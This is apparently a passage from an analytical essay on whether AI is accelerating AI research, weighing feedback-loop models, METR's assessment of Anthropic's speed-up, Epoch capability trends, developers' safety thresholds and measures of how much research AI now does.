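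The answer depends heavily on the inputs. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and it describes only people's productivity, which is one part of research effort. They also cite an estimate, covering every stage of training, that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year. The table shows the loop strength recalculated with these changes. In the rows that give labour half the weight, a fourfold gain in labour only doubles research effort.

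| Growth in algorithmic efficiency per year | Effect of a fourfold labour gain on research effort | Loop strength |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 4 times | 0.56 |
| 3 times | 2 times | 0.28 |
| 10 times | 4 times | 1.18 |
| 10 times | 2 times | 0.59 |

Only one combination passes the threshold, and it doesn't fit the ECI record well. Training compute has been growing four- to fivefold a year, which should add 9 or 10 ECI points annually. Tripling algorithmic efficiency each year adds another 7, bringing the total close to the roughly 15 points a year forecasters had observed by August 2026. Tenfold efficiency growth would have produced a total of about 25 points. The first link may be weaker than 1, because research effort has probably sped up. OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months.

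In *Can AI self-improvement overcome diminishing returns?*, Naam is more pessimistic and thinks the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself.

But an average over 16 points could hide a recent change. Cunningham and colleagues believe that the third link is getting stronger, and they do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. If research effort doubled between two models less than about 4.5 ECI points apart, the loop would be above the threshold between them. Their calculation is therefore better evidence about 2025 and early 2026 than about later periods.

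The loop could also pass the threshold and then fall back below it. Suppose training has two stages that cost the same, and AI learns to make one almost free. The total cost nearly halves, and then the gains stop until someone improves the other stage. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt. They expect AI to help most with work whose results are easy to check, such as making existing code run faster, and less with new architectures. For the same reason, AI could improve rapidly at optimising algorithms without becoming much more useful to the rest of the economy.

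### From doubled progress to tenfold uplift

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, works in the opposite direction in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). She starts from her colleagues' finding that Anthropic's models have been improving about twice as fast as before, and asks how much AI must be helping the company's researchers. Her four-step calculation leads her to conclude that the researcher uplift may be about 10.

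METR's best guess is that the overall rate doubles. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, gives a range of 1.3 to 3 times and attributes about 80% of the speed-up to AI.

**Algorithms improve two to three times as fast.** Effective compute is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms must provide all of the acceleration. If each used to contribute half of the growth, doubling the total growth rate means raising the algorithms' contribution from 0.5 to 1.5 times the old total, so they must improve three times as fast. If algorithms used to contribute two thirds, they must improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra gives a range of 2.5 to 3 and widens it to 2 to 3 because of the uncertainty in the first step.

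**Researchers work four to nine times as fast.** Finding better algorithms takes labour and experiments. Cotra models this with a Cobb-Douglas function, a standard formula in economics that raises each input to a power representing its importance, then multiplies the results. With equal weights, the rate of discovery is proportional to the square root of labour. If the compute for experiments stays fixed, labour must therefore rise fourfold to double the rate of discovery and ninefold to triple it.

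AI's uplift has to keep growing to hold progress at the new speed, because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner while the number of human researchers grows at about its old rate. After several months of this, Cotra thinks the uplift might be about tenfold, although she calls the figure very uncertain. That is close to the 12-fold gain that Anthropic's staff report informally. Cotra stresses that a tenfold uplift is more than a tenfold increase in staff, because it would be as if each researcher lived through ten days for every calendar day.

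The third step depends heavily on how much experiments matter. The table shows the uplift needed before the extra growth in the fourth step.

| Weight of labour | Weight of experiment compute | Uplift if algorithms improve 2 times as fast | Uplift if algorithms improve 3 times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/3 | 1/3 | 2.8 | 5.2 |
| 1/2 | 1/2 | 4 | 9 |
| 1/3 | 2/3 | 8 | 27 |
| 1/4 | 3/4 | 16 | 81 |

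If experiments are more important than Cotra assumes, the same doubling of progress implies a much larger uplift. If the implied uplift is large enough, that is a reason to doubt the premises. Her formula also lets extra labour make up for scarce compute without limit, which may be wrong. If discovery instead depended on the harmonic mean of labour and experiments, even infinitely fast researchers could only double the rate of discovery. Algorithms could then improve 2.5 times as fast only if AI also made experiments more productive.

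A survey in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) offers a rough check on the weights. The median researcher would give up 30% of the team's compute, or 40% of its headcount, to keep coding agents for three months. If those losses are equally harmful, Cotra's formula gives labour a weight of about 0.4, and the uplift in her third step becomes 5 to 15. But the same answers suggest that the agents are worth far less, because a team willing to lose 40% of its people to keep them values them as much as a 1.7-fold increase in labour. OpenAI's researchers may get less from their agents than Anthropic's do, or they may be reluctant to give up colleagues.

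The implied uplift depends just as much on the starting figure for the overall speed-up. With equal weights throughout, a speed-up of 1.3 implies an uplift of about 2.6, while a speed-up of 3 implies an uplift of 25.

The fourth step is hard to satisfy because the uplift from AI has to keep rising quickly. If staff and experiment compute each triple every year, as Cunningham and colleagues assume, total research effort has to grow about 16-fold a year instead of threefold for algorithms to keep improving 2.5 times as fast as before. With equal weights on labour and compute, the uplift would have to double every two and a half months. After half a year it would have risen from about 6 to more than 30, well beyond Cotra's estimate. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* does report that staff's estimates of their own productivity gain doubled within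 a few months. If the uplift stopped rising and progress stayed as fast, something other than AI labour would have to be responsible, or good ideas would be running out more slowly than in the model.

A doubled rate of AI progress does not show that the acceleration will compound. If it does compound, Cotra says, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. In Cunningham and colleagues' model, a feedback loop with a strength of 0.5 turns each gain into a further gain half as large. As long as staff and compute keep growing at their usual rates, these gains (1 + ½ + ¼ + …) eventually double the rate of progress, and the rate then levels off. A strength of 0.56, their rough estimate for Anthropic, would multiply the rate by 2.3. If the strength were above 1, the rate would keep rising after it had doubled, even without faster growth in staff or compute.

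## Is AI progress accelerating, and is AI the cause?

AI progress has probably sped up twice in recent years. The whole industry sped up in 2024, before AI systems could do much AI research. Anthropic seems to have sped up again from about October 2025, around the time its models could first write code for hours without help. Only the second acceleration could be evidence of a feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research.

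### The acceleration of 2024

The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose by roughly 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterward, according to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, which used data up to December 2025. A later Epoch AI estimate, with data up to September 2026, is 14 points a year since September 2024. Progress has continued at about the faster rate for two years but has not clearly sped up again.

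A handful of models can give a different impression. The table shows Epoch AI's scores for four OpenAI models.

| Model | Release | ECI score | Points per year since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 | – |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.3 | 9 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | 12 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 167 | 16 |

The last column suggests that progress is still accelerating, but a small error in one score would noticeably change the rates. If GPT-5's true score were 151, the last two rates would be 13 and 15. Epoch AI's own trend is the better guide because it uses many more models.

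Epoch AI also tested whether the change in 2024 was real. It fitted several curves to four measures of capability and compared how well each predicted data left out of the fit. Three of the measures, including the ECI and METR's time horizon, showed strong evidence of acceleration. The acceleration appears to have come from reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering.

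AI help with research came too late to explain this. Popst, a commenter on the AI Alignment Forum, notes that the ECI sped up at least 18 months before AI coding tools could have made much difference to researchers. Popst suspects that the faster pace is temporary, because laboratories were expanding expensive training methods from a very low base. If a training stage takes 1% of a company's budget, making it ten times as large raises total spending by 9%. If it takes half the budget, the same expansion multiplies total spending by 5.5.

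*METR Time Horizons*, a forum post written when horizons were doubling every three and a half months, similarly argues that companies cannot keep expanding their chip supply so quickly for more than a few years. It concludes that either the tests will saturate without AGI, the pace will slow markedly in 2026 or 2027, or AGI will arrive in the late 2020s. The frontier ECI had not slowed by September 2026, but a slowdown could still come in 2027.

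### Why time horizons stopped being informative

METR's 50% time horizon was 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025, about 3.5 hours for GPT-5 that August, and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. For an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, METR could say only that the horizon was at least 16 hours.

In January 2026, METR put the doubling time at 89 days since 2024, compared with about 196 days since 2019. It corrected its method in March, which lowered some recent values by up to 20%. Later estimates by the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic are closer to four months.

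To measure a model's horizon, METR gives it tasks of different lengths, fits a curve of its success rate against task length, and finds the length at which the curve crosses 50%. This requires some tasks that the model usually fails. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks METR had, so METR had little evidence of where its limit lay. The newsletter Understanding AI concluded that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration of the preceding months was real or a statistical artefact.

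METR has since said that its current tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. If the horizon has doubled every four months since Opus 4.6, it would have reached 48 hours by October 2026, which is longer than a normal working week. To measure that, METR would need many tasks that take a skilled person weeks, and would have to time people on them or estimate how long they take. The time horizon therefore can't show whether progress sped up again in 2026.

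### Naam's challenge

Ramez Naam made the sceptical case in a September 2026 essay, *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* He reads OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat, even though its models have improved on many other tests. If better models were not becoming better researchers, the feedback loop would lack a necessary step.

Naam estimates that the loop is five to ten times too weak to sustain itself, which puts its present strength between 0.1 and 0.2. In the model that Cunningham and colleagues use, a loop that weak eventually raises the rate of progress by 11% to 25%. The frontier is rising at 15 points a year, so this would add about 2 to 4 points a year, which would be hard to distinguish from ordinary variation between releases. The frontier's steady rise is what one would expect if Naam is right, but it could also look steady if the loop had only recently become stronger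 or were strong at only one company.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best evidence against Naam comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that a small team spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. Anthropic gave the team records of training compute, test scores for unreleased models, its own analyses of how much AI was helping, and forecasts for a future model. It refused a few of METR's requests for data.

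Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models on AECI, its internal version of the ECI, have risen 1.9 times as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). That baseline begins only a month before the industry-wide acceleration in 2024, so METR is not counting that acceleration a second time.

The interval reflects the statistical uncertainty in one analysis, and other reasonable analyses produce different estimates. Lorica reports estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, depending on how METR treated the benchmarks, and 1.4 when the analysis includes other developers' models. Rodriguez adds that METR tried different statistical methods, changed the set of benchmarks and left out particular models. Almost every version still gave a speed-up of around two.

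Toby Ord reads the same scores differently. Claude Mythos came from a much larger training run than its predecessors, and a jump in size usually brings a one-off jump in ability. A single jump makes the average slope steeper even if progress is no faster before or after it. Allowing for this, Ord finds that progress is only about 1.4 times as fast as it used to be.

The models that followed Mythos help test Ord's explanation, since progress should return to its old pace after a one-off jump. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that public models alone could support the case for a single jump, but he thinks Anthropic's newer internal models rule it out because their scores continue along the steeper line. However, there are only three of these internal models. Even by Ord's figure, progress is 40% faster.

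| How the speed-up was estimated | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| AECI, including unreleased models | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5, without the newest internal models | 1.7 |
| Treating Mythos as a one-off jump | 1.4 |
| Including other developers' models | 1.4 |
| Range across METR's benchmark analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 (plausibly 1.3 to 3) |

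METR's overall judgement also draws on evidence it could not publish. Most of the staff on the project came to believe that Anthropic's progress on well-defined tasks had roughly doubled, though METR reports that the team still disagreed considerably. They started from the view that a marked acceleration would be surprising, because without faster growth in compute, other inputs would have to increase remarkably to overcome diminishing returns.

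Others were surprised too. According to Mowshowitz, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. Their surprise makes wishful thinking a less likely explanation of the result, although people who were not surprised, such as Mowshowitz, would say the original forecasts were careless.

### How Anthropic could speed up alone

Anthropic could be improving twice as fast even though the industry frontier has stayed close to its trend, because the frontier ECI records only the best score any developer has achieved. A company that is behind can accelerate for a long time without affecting it.

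Suppose, for example, that including other developers' models lowers the estimated speed-up from 1.9 to 1.4 because the rest of the industry had been improving faster than Anthropic. If the industry's pace was 15 points a year, Anthropic's would have risen from about 11 to 21, and Anthropic would then gain 6 points a year on the leaders. If it was 6 points behind in October 2025, it would draw level in October 2026, and a chart of the frontier would show nothing unusual until then. These numbers are only illustrative, since Anthropic's index differs from the public one and nobody has published how far behind Anthropic started.

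Unreleased models widen the discrepancy further, because METR counted them and public charts do not.

Catching up is also a rival explanation for the acceleration. A company that is behind can learn from its competitors which methods work, which takes less effort than finding them first. According to Rodriguez, METR considers this possible and also suggests that Anthropic may have tuned its earlier models less closely to the tests than its rivals did. Karthik Tadepalli, an economist, checked the result against public data expecting to cast doubt on it, but came away convinced.

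The two explanations lead to different predictions for 2027. If Anthropic was catching up, its progress should slow to the industry's pace once it reaches the frontier. If its models are causing the faster progress, that progress should stay fast, and the public frontier should eventually rise faster too, unless Anthropic doesn't release its best models.

The steady frontier also raises a problem for METR's explanation. OpenAI and Google have capable coding models of their own, so AI should be speeding up their research too. Perhaps Anthropic's researchers make better use of their models, or the effect is too recent to show in the other companies' public releases. Or part of Anthropic's speed-up may have nothing to do with AI.

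### Is AI responsible?

METR is confident that compute did not cause the acceleration. Anthropic uses far more compute than it did a year ago, but its compute was also growing quickly before October 2025. Steady exponential growth in compute produces roughly steady progress on the index, so compute could explain an acceleration only if its growth had also sped up. METR found that this growth had not sped up enough.

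Rodriguez says that other causes, such as a hiring spree, a large new source of data or a research breakthrough, may have started the acceleration but cannot explain why it has lasted. A breakthrough, for example, raises capabilities once, and then progress returns to its old pace unless another follows. METR thinks that causes other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025 and that AI's contribution has grown since. Its best guess is that AI now accounts for about 80% of the speed-up.

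If progress has doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI has added 0.8 times the old rate. Without AI help for its researchers, Anthropic would still progress 1.2 times as fast as before, so 40% of its current progress (0.8 out of 2) would be due to AI. In the model used by Cunningham and colleagues, that 40% is also the strength of the loop once the rate of progress has settled. The table repeats the calculation for other estimates, keeping the 80% attribution.

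| Overall speed-up | Pace without AI help | Strength of the loop | How many times stronger it must become to sustain itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.06 | 0.18 | 5.4 |
| 1.4 | 1.08 | 0.23 | 4.4 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 0.40 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 1.4 | 0.53 | 1.9 |

Naam's claim that the loop must become five to ten times stronger to sustain itself fits only the bottom of METR's range. At METR's central estimate, the loop would still fall short, but by much less than he thinks. The calculation may also understate the loop's strength, because the gains from AI take time to build up and Anthropic's rate of progress may not have settled yet.

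The 80% figure is harder to check than the speed-up itself. Timing is one argument for it, since progress sped up at about the time Claude became able to code by itself for hours. But METR also thinks other causes mattered a great deal in late 2025, so the start date is weak evidence for AI's role. The continued acceleration is better evidence, provided no other new cause took over.

Researchers' accounts also suggest that AI is speeding up progress. One researcher told METR that the company was finding promising directions because people could give Claude ten ideas and see which ones worked. The Indian Express reports that most of the gain still comes from AI assisting human researchers, but that there are some signs fully autonomous work will soon play a larger role. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that staff also describe enormous productivity gains in informal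 polls, which METR considers very weak evidence.

The baseline is also uncertain. METR acknowledges that Anthropic may have progressed unusually slowly between 2023 and 2025, which would leave less acceleration to attribute to AI. If Anthropic's normal pace was 20% faster than the recorded one, the speed-up falls from 1.9 times to about 1.6 times. If it was 40% faster, the speed-up falls to about 1.4 times.

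AECI may also exaggerate the improvement because it relies on tasks with answers that are easy to check, and developers can train models directly on such tasks. The pace of progress on the index could therefore double while progress on messier work, such as choosing a research direction or running a project with other people, continued at its old pace, so METR limits its conclusion to well-defined tasks.

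However, METR found evidence that growth in AECI has sometimes understated the growth in AI's practical effects, and that some growth rates have risen further in recent months. Rodriguez gives the example of mathematics, where progress on tests has not sped up much even though AI systems are reportedly now solving famous problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades.

METR also looked for anything likely to stop the acceleration within the next 12 months, such as a shortage of compute, data or new ideas for algorithms, and found no significant bottleneck. It has little confidence in this conclusion because its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information.

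### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information from METR's report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including METR's reasons for attributing most of the continuing acceleration to AI. Anthropic told METR it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers go faster.

In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish gives a longer defence of the redactions. He accepts that they make METR's work harder to check, but argues that publishing the exact causes of the speed-up would give competitors a roadmap and increase the risks that worry METR. If he is right, the research has produced methods that other companies could copy. That is consistent with real acceleration, but it does not show that AI found those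 methods.

The redactions also affect Ord's objection. Buck Shlegeris, another AI safety researcher, replies that the test scores were not METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the part that Anthropic allowed it to publish. METR says the hidden evidence made it take the doubling more seriously. But it also says that much of this evidence has several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations are unsure how to combine it. Someone who saw all the evidence might therefore still disagree with METR.

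METR has some independence from Anthropic, the company it assessed. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment for such work, although AI companies give it free use of their models. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, so it had a reason to impress investors with fast progress. It also had a reason to avoid alarming regulators, so it is hard to say whether its choices about what to disclose would make progress look faster or slower.

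A reader who cannot inspect the evidence should give the finding less weight. In the earlier illustration, a doubling not explained by compute had probabilities of 0.7 and 0.2 under the two trajectories, a likelihood ratio of 3.5. Suppose that METR had a 90% chance of reporting such a doubling if it was real, and a 20% chance if it was not. The probabilities of METR's report are then:

- explosion-driven: 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69
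- diffusion-driven: 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.34

The ratio falls to about 2. Someone who began at even odds would put the probability of an explosion at 67%, instead of the 78% they would give if they were certain of the doubling. Publishing the evidence could close part of that gap by making a false finding easier to detect.

### Thresholds set in advance

Before METR's assessment began, Anthropic had already set its own signpost in its safety rules, the Responsible Scaling Policy, which include a threshold for dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. According to Cotra's summary of the July 2026 version, the threshold is met if Anthropic observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. The speedup must also be plausibly due to AI automating that research, rather than to faster growth in compute or other inputs.

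Comparing progress with the fastest earlier rate prevents an unusually slow period from triggering the threshold by accident. METR got its figure of 1.9 by comparing recent progress with the whole period from March 2024 to October 2025, which is not quite the same comparison. The figure also covers only well-defined tasks, whereas the threshold concerns overall progress. But the words "expect" and "plausible" make the threshold easier to meet, because Anthropic does not have to wait for proof.

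In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion for Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models, but not with the reasoning. The argument relied on a small staff survey in which Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". Anthropic also overlooked the possibility that AI could substantially speed up research long before it could do all of it.

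By August, the question was whether the pace of progress had already doubled. In its public risk report, Anthropic said that AI was making research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite. Anthropic thought its central estimate, just below 2, was more likely to be too high than too low, but it also considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private report.

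The margins of error were too wide to know whether the true figure was above or below 2. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published alongside the main assessment, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

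The wording matters because Anthropic has tied precautions to this threshold. Rodriguez explains that by the time Anthropic crosses it, the company plans to have made its models much harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens within its own AI development. A company that reports 1.97 as "less than 2" gains time to prepare, even though the risk is practically the same as at 2.

Anthropic stated in its share offering documents in early November that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra thinks it already has. Rodriguez reports that the company declares in its latest filing that it has crossed the threshold, based on both its current pace and what it expects from its next models. Anthropic said it was evaluating the implications. McCandlish had promised that, within weeks of METR's report, the company would publish its own analysis of its progress, including where it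 stood against the policy.

In the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the "High" level for self-improvement if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. This threshold measures assistance, and a model could meet it without AI progress accelerating much if experiments or compute remained the bottleneck. A model at that level would therefore be only weak evidence of an intelligence explosion.

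The "Critical" level is much closer to a signpost for an explosion. A model can reach it by being a superhuman AI researcher, or by producing a generation's worth of improvement (OpenAI's example is the advance from o1 to o3) in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and keeping this up for several months. The second test requires a fivefold speed-up, so a company whose progress had doubled could cross Anthropic's threshold and still be far from OpenAI's.

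## How much AI research is done by AI, and what does the share show?

METR's estimate that AI caused most of Anthropic's speed-up relies on evidence that the public cannot see. The laboratories do publish other figures about AI's part in their research, but these figures measure four different things:

- **Code share** is the fraction of new code that AI writes.
- **AI-led share** is the fraction of research work in which AI does most of a task while a person supervises.
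- **Researcher uplift** is the factor by which AI multiplies what a researcher gets done in a given time.
- **Programme speed** is how fast a laboratory's models improve, compared with how fast they would improve without AI.

AI could write nearly all of a laboratory's code without helping it find better training methods any sooner. The speed of the research programme is the best guide to the strength of the feedback loop, but the hardest of the four to measure.

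### What a bottleneck does to a large share

Suppose a research project takes 100 days of work, and AI learns to do 80 of them instantly. The other 20 days are unchanged, so the same staff can now finish five projects in the time they used to need for one. Improving the AI further makes no difference, because its part already takes no time. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law. If AI does a fraction *p* of the old work *s* times as fast:

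speed-up of the whole = 1 ÷ ((1 − *p*) + *p* ÷ *s*)

| Share of the old work that AI does | Speed-up if AI's part takes no time | Speed-up if AI's part is 4 times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 26% | 1.35 | 1.24 |
| 50% | 2 | 1.6 |
| 80% | 5 | 2.5 |
| 90% | 10 | 3.1 |
| 99% | 100 | 3.9 |

Even the fivefold figure holds only if people can switch to the work AI cannot do. A laboratory might have 80 programmers and 20 code reviewers, all fully occupied. If AI takes over all the programming but the programmers can't review code, the reviewers still approve the same amount each week and the laboratory is no faster. Anthropic has run into a milder version of this problem. The Decoder and The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* both report that human code review has become the company's bottleneck.

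The same arithmetic makes the share a poor early warning. If AI's part takes no time, raising its share from 98% to 99% doubles the overall speed, from 50 times the all-human speed to 100 times. Chan, Padarath and colleagues warn in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) that automating the last human task could greatly accelerate progress while barely changing the measured level of automation.

### The laboratories' own figures

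| Figure | What it counts | Who made the rating |
|---|---|---|
| Google, 50% | New code that AI generates | Google |
| Anthropic, over 80% in May 2026 | Merged code that Claude wrote | Anthropic |
| Anthropic, 26% in August 2026 | AI research and development that Claude "leads" | Anthropic, using its own models and a scale from Epoch AI |
| OpenAI, "automated research intern" in September 2026 | Well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days | OpenAI |

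Google's figure comes from an earnings call by its parent company, Alphabet, and covers the company's code in general, much of it unrelated to AI research. Anthropic's figure comes from its June 2026 post *When AI builds itself*, which puts the share in the low single digits before February 2025. "Merged" code is code the company has accepted into its shared codebase.

AI's share of code is also rising outside the laboratories. Chan and colleagues cite a 2025 survey in which 47% of developers used AI tools daily, and The Next Web reports that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, accounts for 4.5% of all public commits (saved changes to code) on GitHub. A laboratory where AI writes much of the code may simply have adopted the tools early because it makes them.

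The share of code written by AI also doesn't show how much human work AI has replaced. If a company produces eight times as much code as before and AI writes 90% of it, people still write 80% as much as they used to.

Anthropic's index of AI-led research is a more relevant measure. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging* describes its scale, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL3, AI "collaborates" by doing large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, it "leads" by completing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Claude led less than 1% of the work in February 2026 and 26% in August. It collaborated or led in more than 90%, and worked fully autonomously in none of the areas Anthropic measured.

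Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, calls this the clearest indication yet that AI can help speed up the development of future models. The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* puts the AI-led share at 1% in March, so it rose to 26% in five months. But Anthropic's index measures who does the work, not how much time that saves, so the same figures are compatible with different speed-ups. If the AI-led 26% took no time and nothing else changed, research would be 1.35 times as fast. If, in addition, the 64% in which AI collaborates took half as long, research would be 2.4 times as fast.

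These calculations also assume that people used to do the tasks AI now leads. But AI makes some work so easy that researchers take on tasks they would otherwise have skipped. If a laboratory used to do 100 tasks and now has AI do 35 extra ones, AI leads 26% of its work (35 out of 135) without having taken over any of the old tasks. That example is extreme, but extra tasks probably account for some of the rise.

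Anthropic built the index from Slack messages and other internal records, and its own models made the ratings. The index may miss work that leaves few written traces, such as a conversation that changes a research plan. An independent rater with access to the same records could check the ratings for bias, but could not detect work that nobody wrote down.

On 6 September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* its "intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks lasting a few days under human direction. OpenAI says people still set its research priorities. The company made its own measurements. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), more than half of the agents' successful tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed human intervention. A system that needs this much help can be very useful, but its supervisor's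 time becomes a bottleneck. OpenAI's next target is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

### Measuring the speed-up with experiments

Uplift is the easiest of the four quantities for people to misjudge in their own work. METR's 2025 trial randomly assigned whether open-source developers could use AI on each task. The tasks took 19% longer with AI, but the developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster. Taking 19% longer means working at 0.84 times the normal speed, so the developers overestimated their speed with AI by a factor of about 1.4.

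The trial is good evidence about self-reports but poor evidence about laboratories in late 2026, because it tested early-2025 tools on developers who were not doing AI research. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, attributes part of the slowdown to the developers' inexperience with AI, which would not apply to Anthropic's staff.

METR has found it hard to repeat the experiment. Kwa says that developers came to value AI so much that they were reluctant to work without it, which ruled out another randomised trial. If the people who gain most refuse to take part, a trial will underestimate the average gain. The 4% gain in coding that forecasters took from METR in August may therefore be too low. Newer data in METR's February progress report (METR, 2026) are more favourable to AI, although measured gains remain smaller than self-reported ones.

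In survey results that METR (2026) published in May, technical workers' median estimates were that AI made them 3 times as fast but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the question. The gap makes sense because someone who can produce a chart ten times as fast may make ten charts where one would do, and the other nine add little.

Asked the same question about three dates, respondents estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and they expected 2.5 by March 2027. The 2025 figure is a reason to treat these estimates with caution, because developers in the trial were slower with AI at about that time. METR staff gave the lowest estimates, perhaps because they knew the trial's result.

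### What eight times as much code implies

Kwa tries to work out researcher uplift without asking anyone how productive they feel. He starts from Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. If coding used to take half of a researcher's time, and AI does not help with anything else, the Cobb-Douglas formula gives:

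uplift = 8^0.5 = 2.83

Extra code might be less useful than this formula assumes if researchers who code faster soon run out of ideas to test, or more useful if code can replace other kinds of work. Kwa therefore varies the *elasticity of substitution*, which measures how easily more code can make up for less of everything else. For each value, he calculates how much faster coding must have become for researchers to produce eight times as much code. The last column extends his formula to show what would happen if AI then doubled coding speed again.

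| Elasticity of substitution | Coding speed-up needed | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift now | Uplift if coding speed doubles again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (code is a poor substitute) | 23 times | 17% | 2.75 | 3.0 |
| 1 (the Cobb-Douglas case) | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 | 4.0 |
| 2 (code is a good substitute) | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 | 5.3 |

Kwa considers the estimate robust because the present uplift is almost the same in every row. If code is a poor substitute for other work, researchers must have sped up their coding enormously, and they now spend most of their time on that other work. A smaller speed-up was enough to produce the same uplift if code is a good substitute, because researchers now code nearly all day.

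At an elasticity of 0.5, even infinitely fast coding could only raise the uplift to 4, so AI would have to get better at the rest of research before it could help much more. At an elasticity of 2, however, better coding alone would keep raising the uplift. The best way to tell these cases apart is to find out how researchers now spend their time.

Kwa also rules out other work being a strict bottleneck. If coding once took half the day, researchers who stopped coding altogether could at most double their other work. With a strict bottleneck, they would then need only twice as much code, but Anthropic reports eight times as much. The argument only works if researchers produce code because it is useful.

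That assumption may not hold, because AI may write more lines to do the same job. For ten developers in METR's trial, code written with AI allowed was 1.22 to 2.57 times as long as code written with AI disallowed (95% confidence interval). Dividing by a central estimate of 1.83 cuts the eightfold increase to about 4.4-fold. Kwa gives examples of barely useful code from METR, such as code that redid a project's entire statistical method for one sanity check. Researchers may also write code because coding has become more fun.

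Another METR researcher, Nate Rush, accepts that a twofold uplift is plausible but thinks Kwa relies too heavily on one measure. If AI code is 1.5 times as long and half of it is nearly worthless, the real increase is only about 2.5 times. Kwa also assumes that coding used to take half of researchers' time, which is uncertain. The table uses Kwa's simple formula to show how both doubts affect the estimate.

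| Increase in useful code | Coding was 30% of the job | Coding was 50% | Coding was 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 times (no discount) | 1.9 | 2.8 | 4.3 |
| 4.4 times (longer code) | 1.6 | 2.1 | 2.8 |
| 2.5 times (Rush's discount) | 1.3 | 1.6 | 1.9 |

Kwa's central estimate of the uplift is about 2.5, which allows for AI probably speeding up routine code more than important code. He argues that longer code cannot explain most of the recent growth in output per person, because AI already wrote most of the code in late 2025. Output was 2.5 times the old level at that point, and it rose to 5.8 times and then 8 times over the next two quarters. The uplift could also be higher than he estimates. If AI made the rest of research 1.3 times as fast, his basic figure would rise from 2.83 to 3.22.

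Research also needs compute, so programme speed rises by less than uplift, as in Cotra's calculation. Kwa cites a version of the formula from Greenblatt that gives labour a weight of 0.55. With that weight, an uplift of 2.83 makes research 1.77 times as fast, and doubling its speed takes an uplift of about 3.5. This helps explain how Anthropic could say in April that AI's effect was "well short of" a doubling even if its researchers were getting more than twice as much done. Anthropic added that the gains were mostly in engineering rather than research judgement.

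### Research without a clear score

Judgement is harder to test than coding because there is often no answer key. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 questions from two unpublished research papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. A repeat of one test with GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar outcome.

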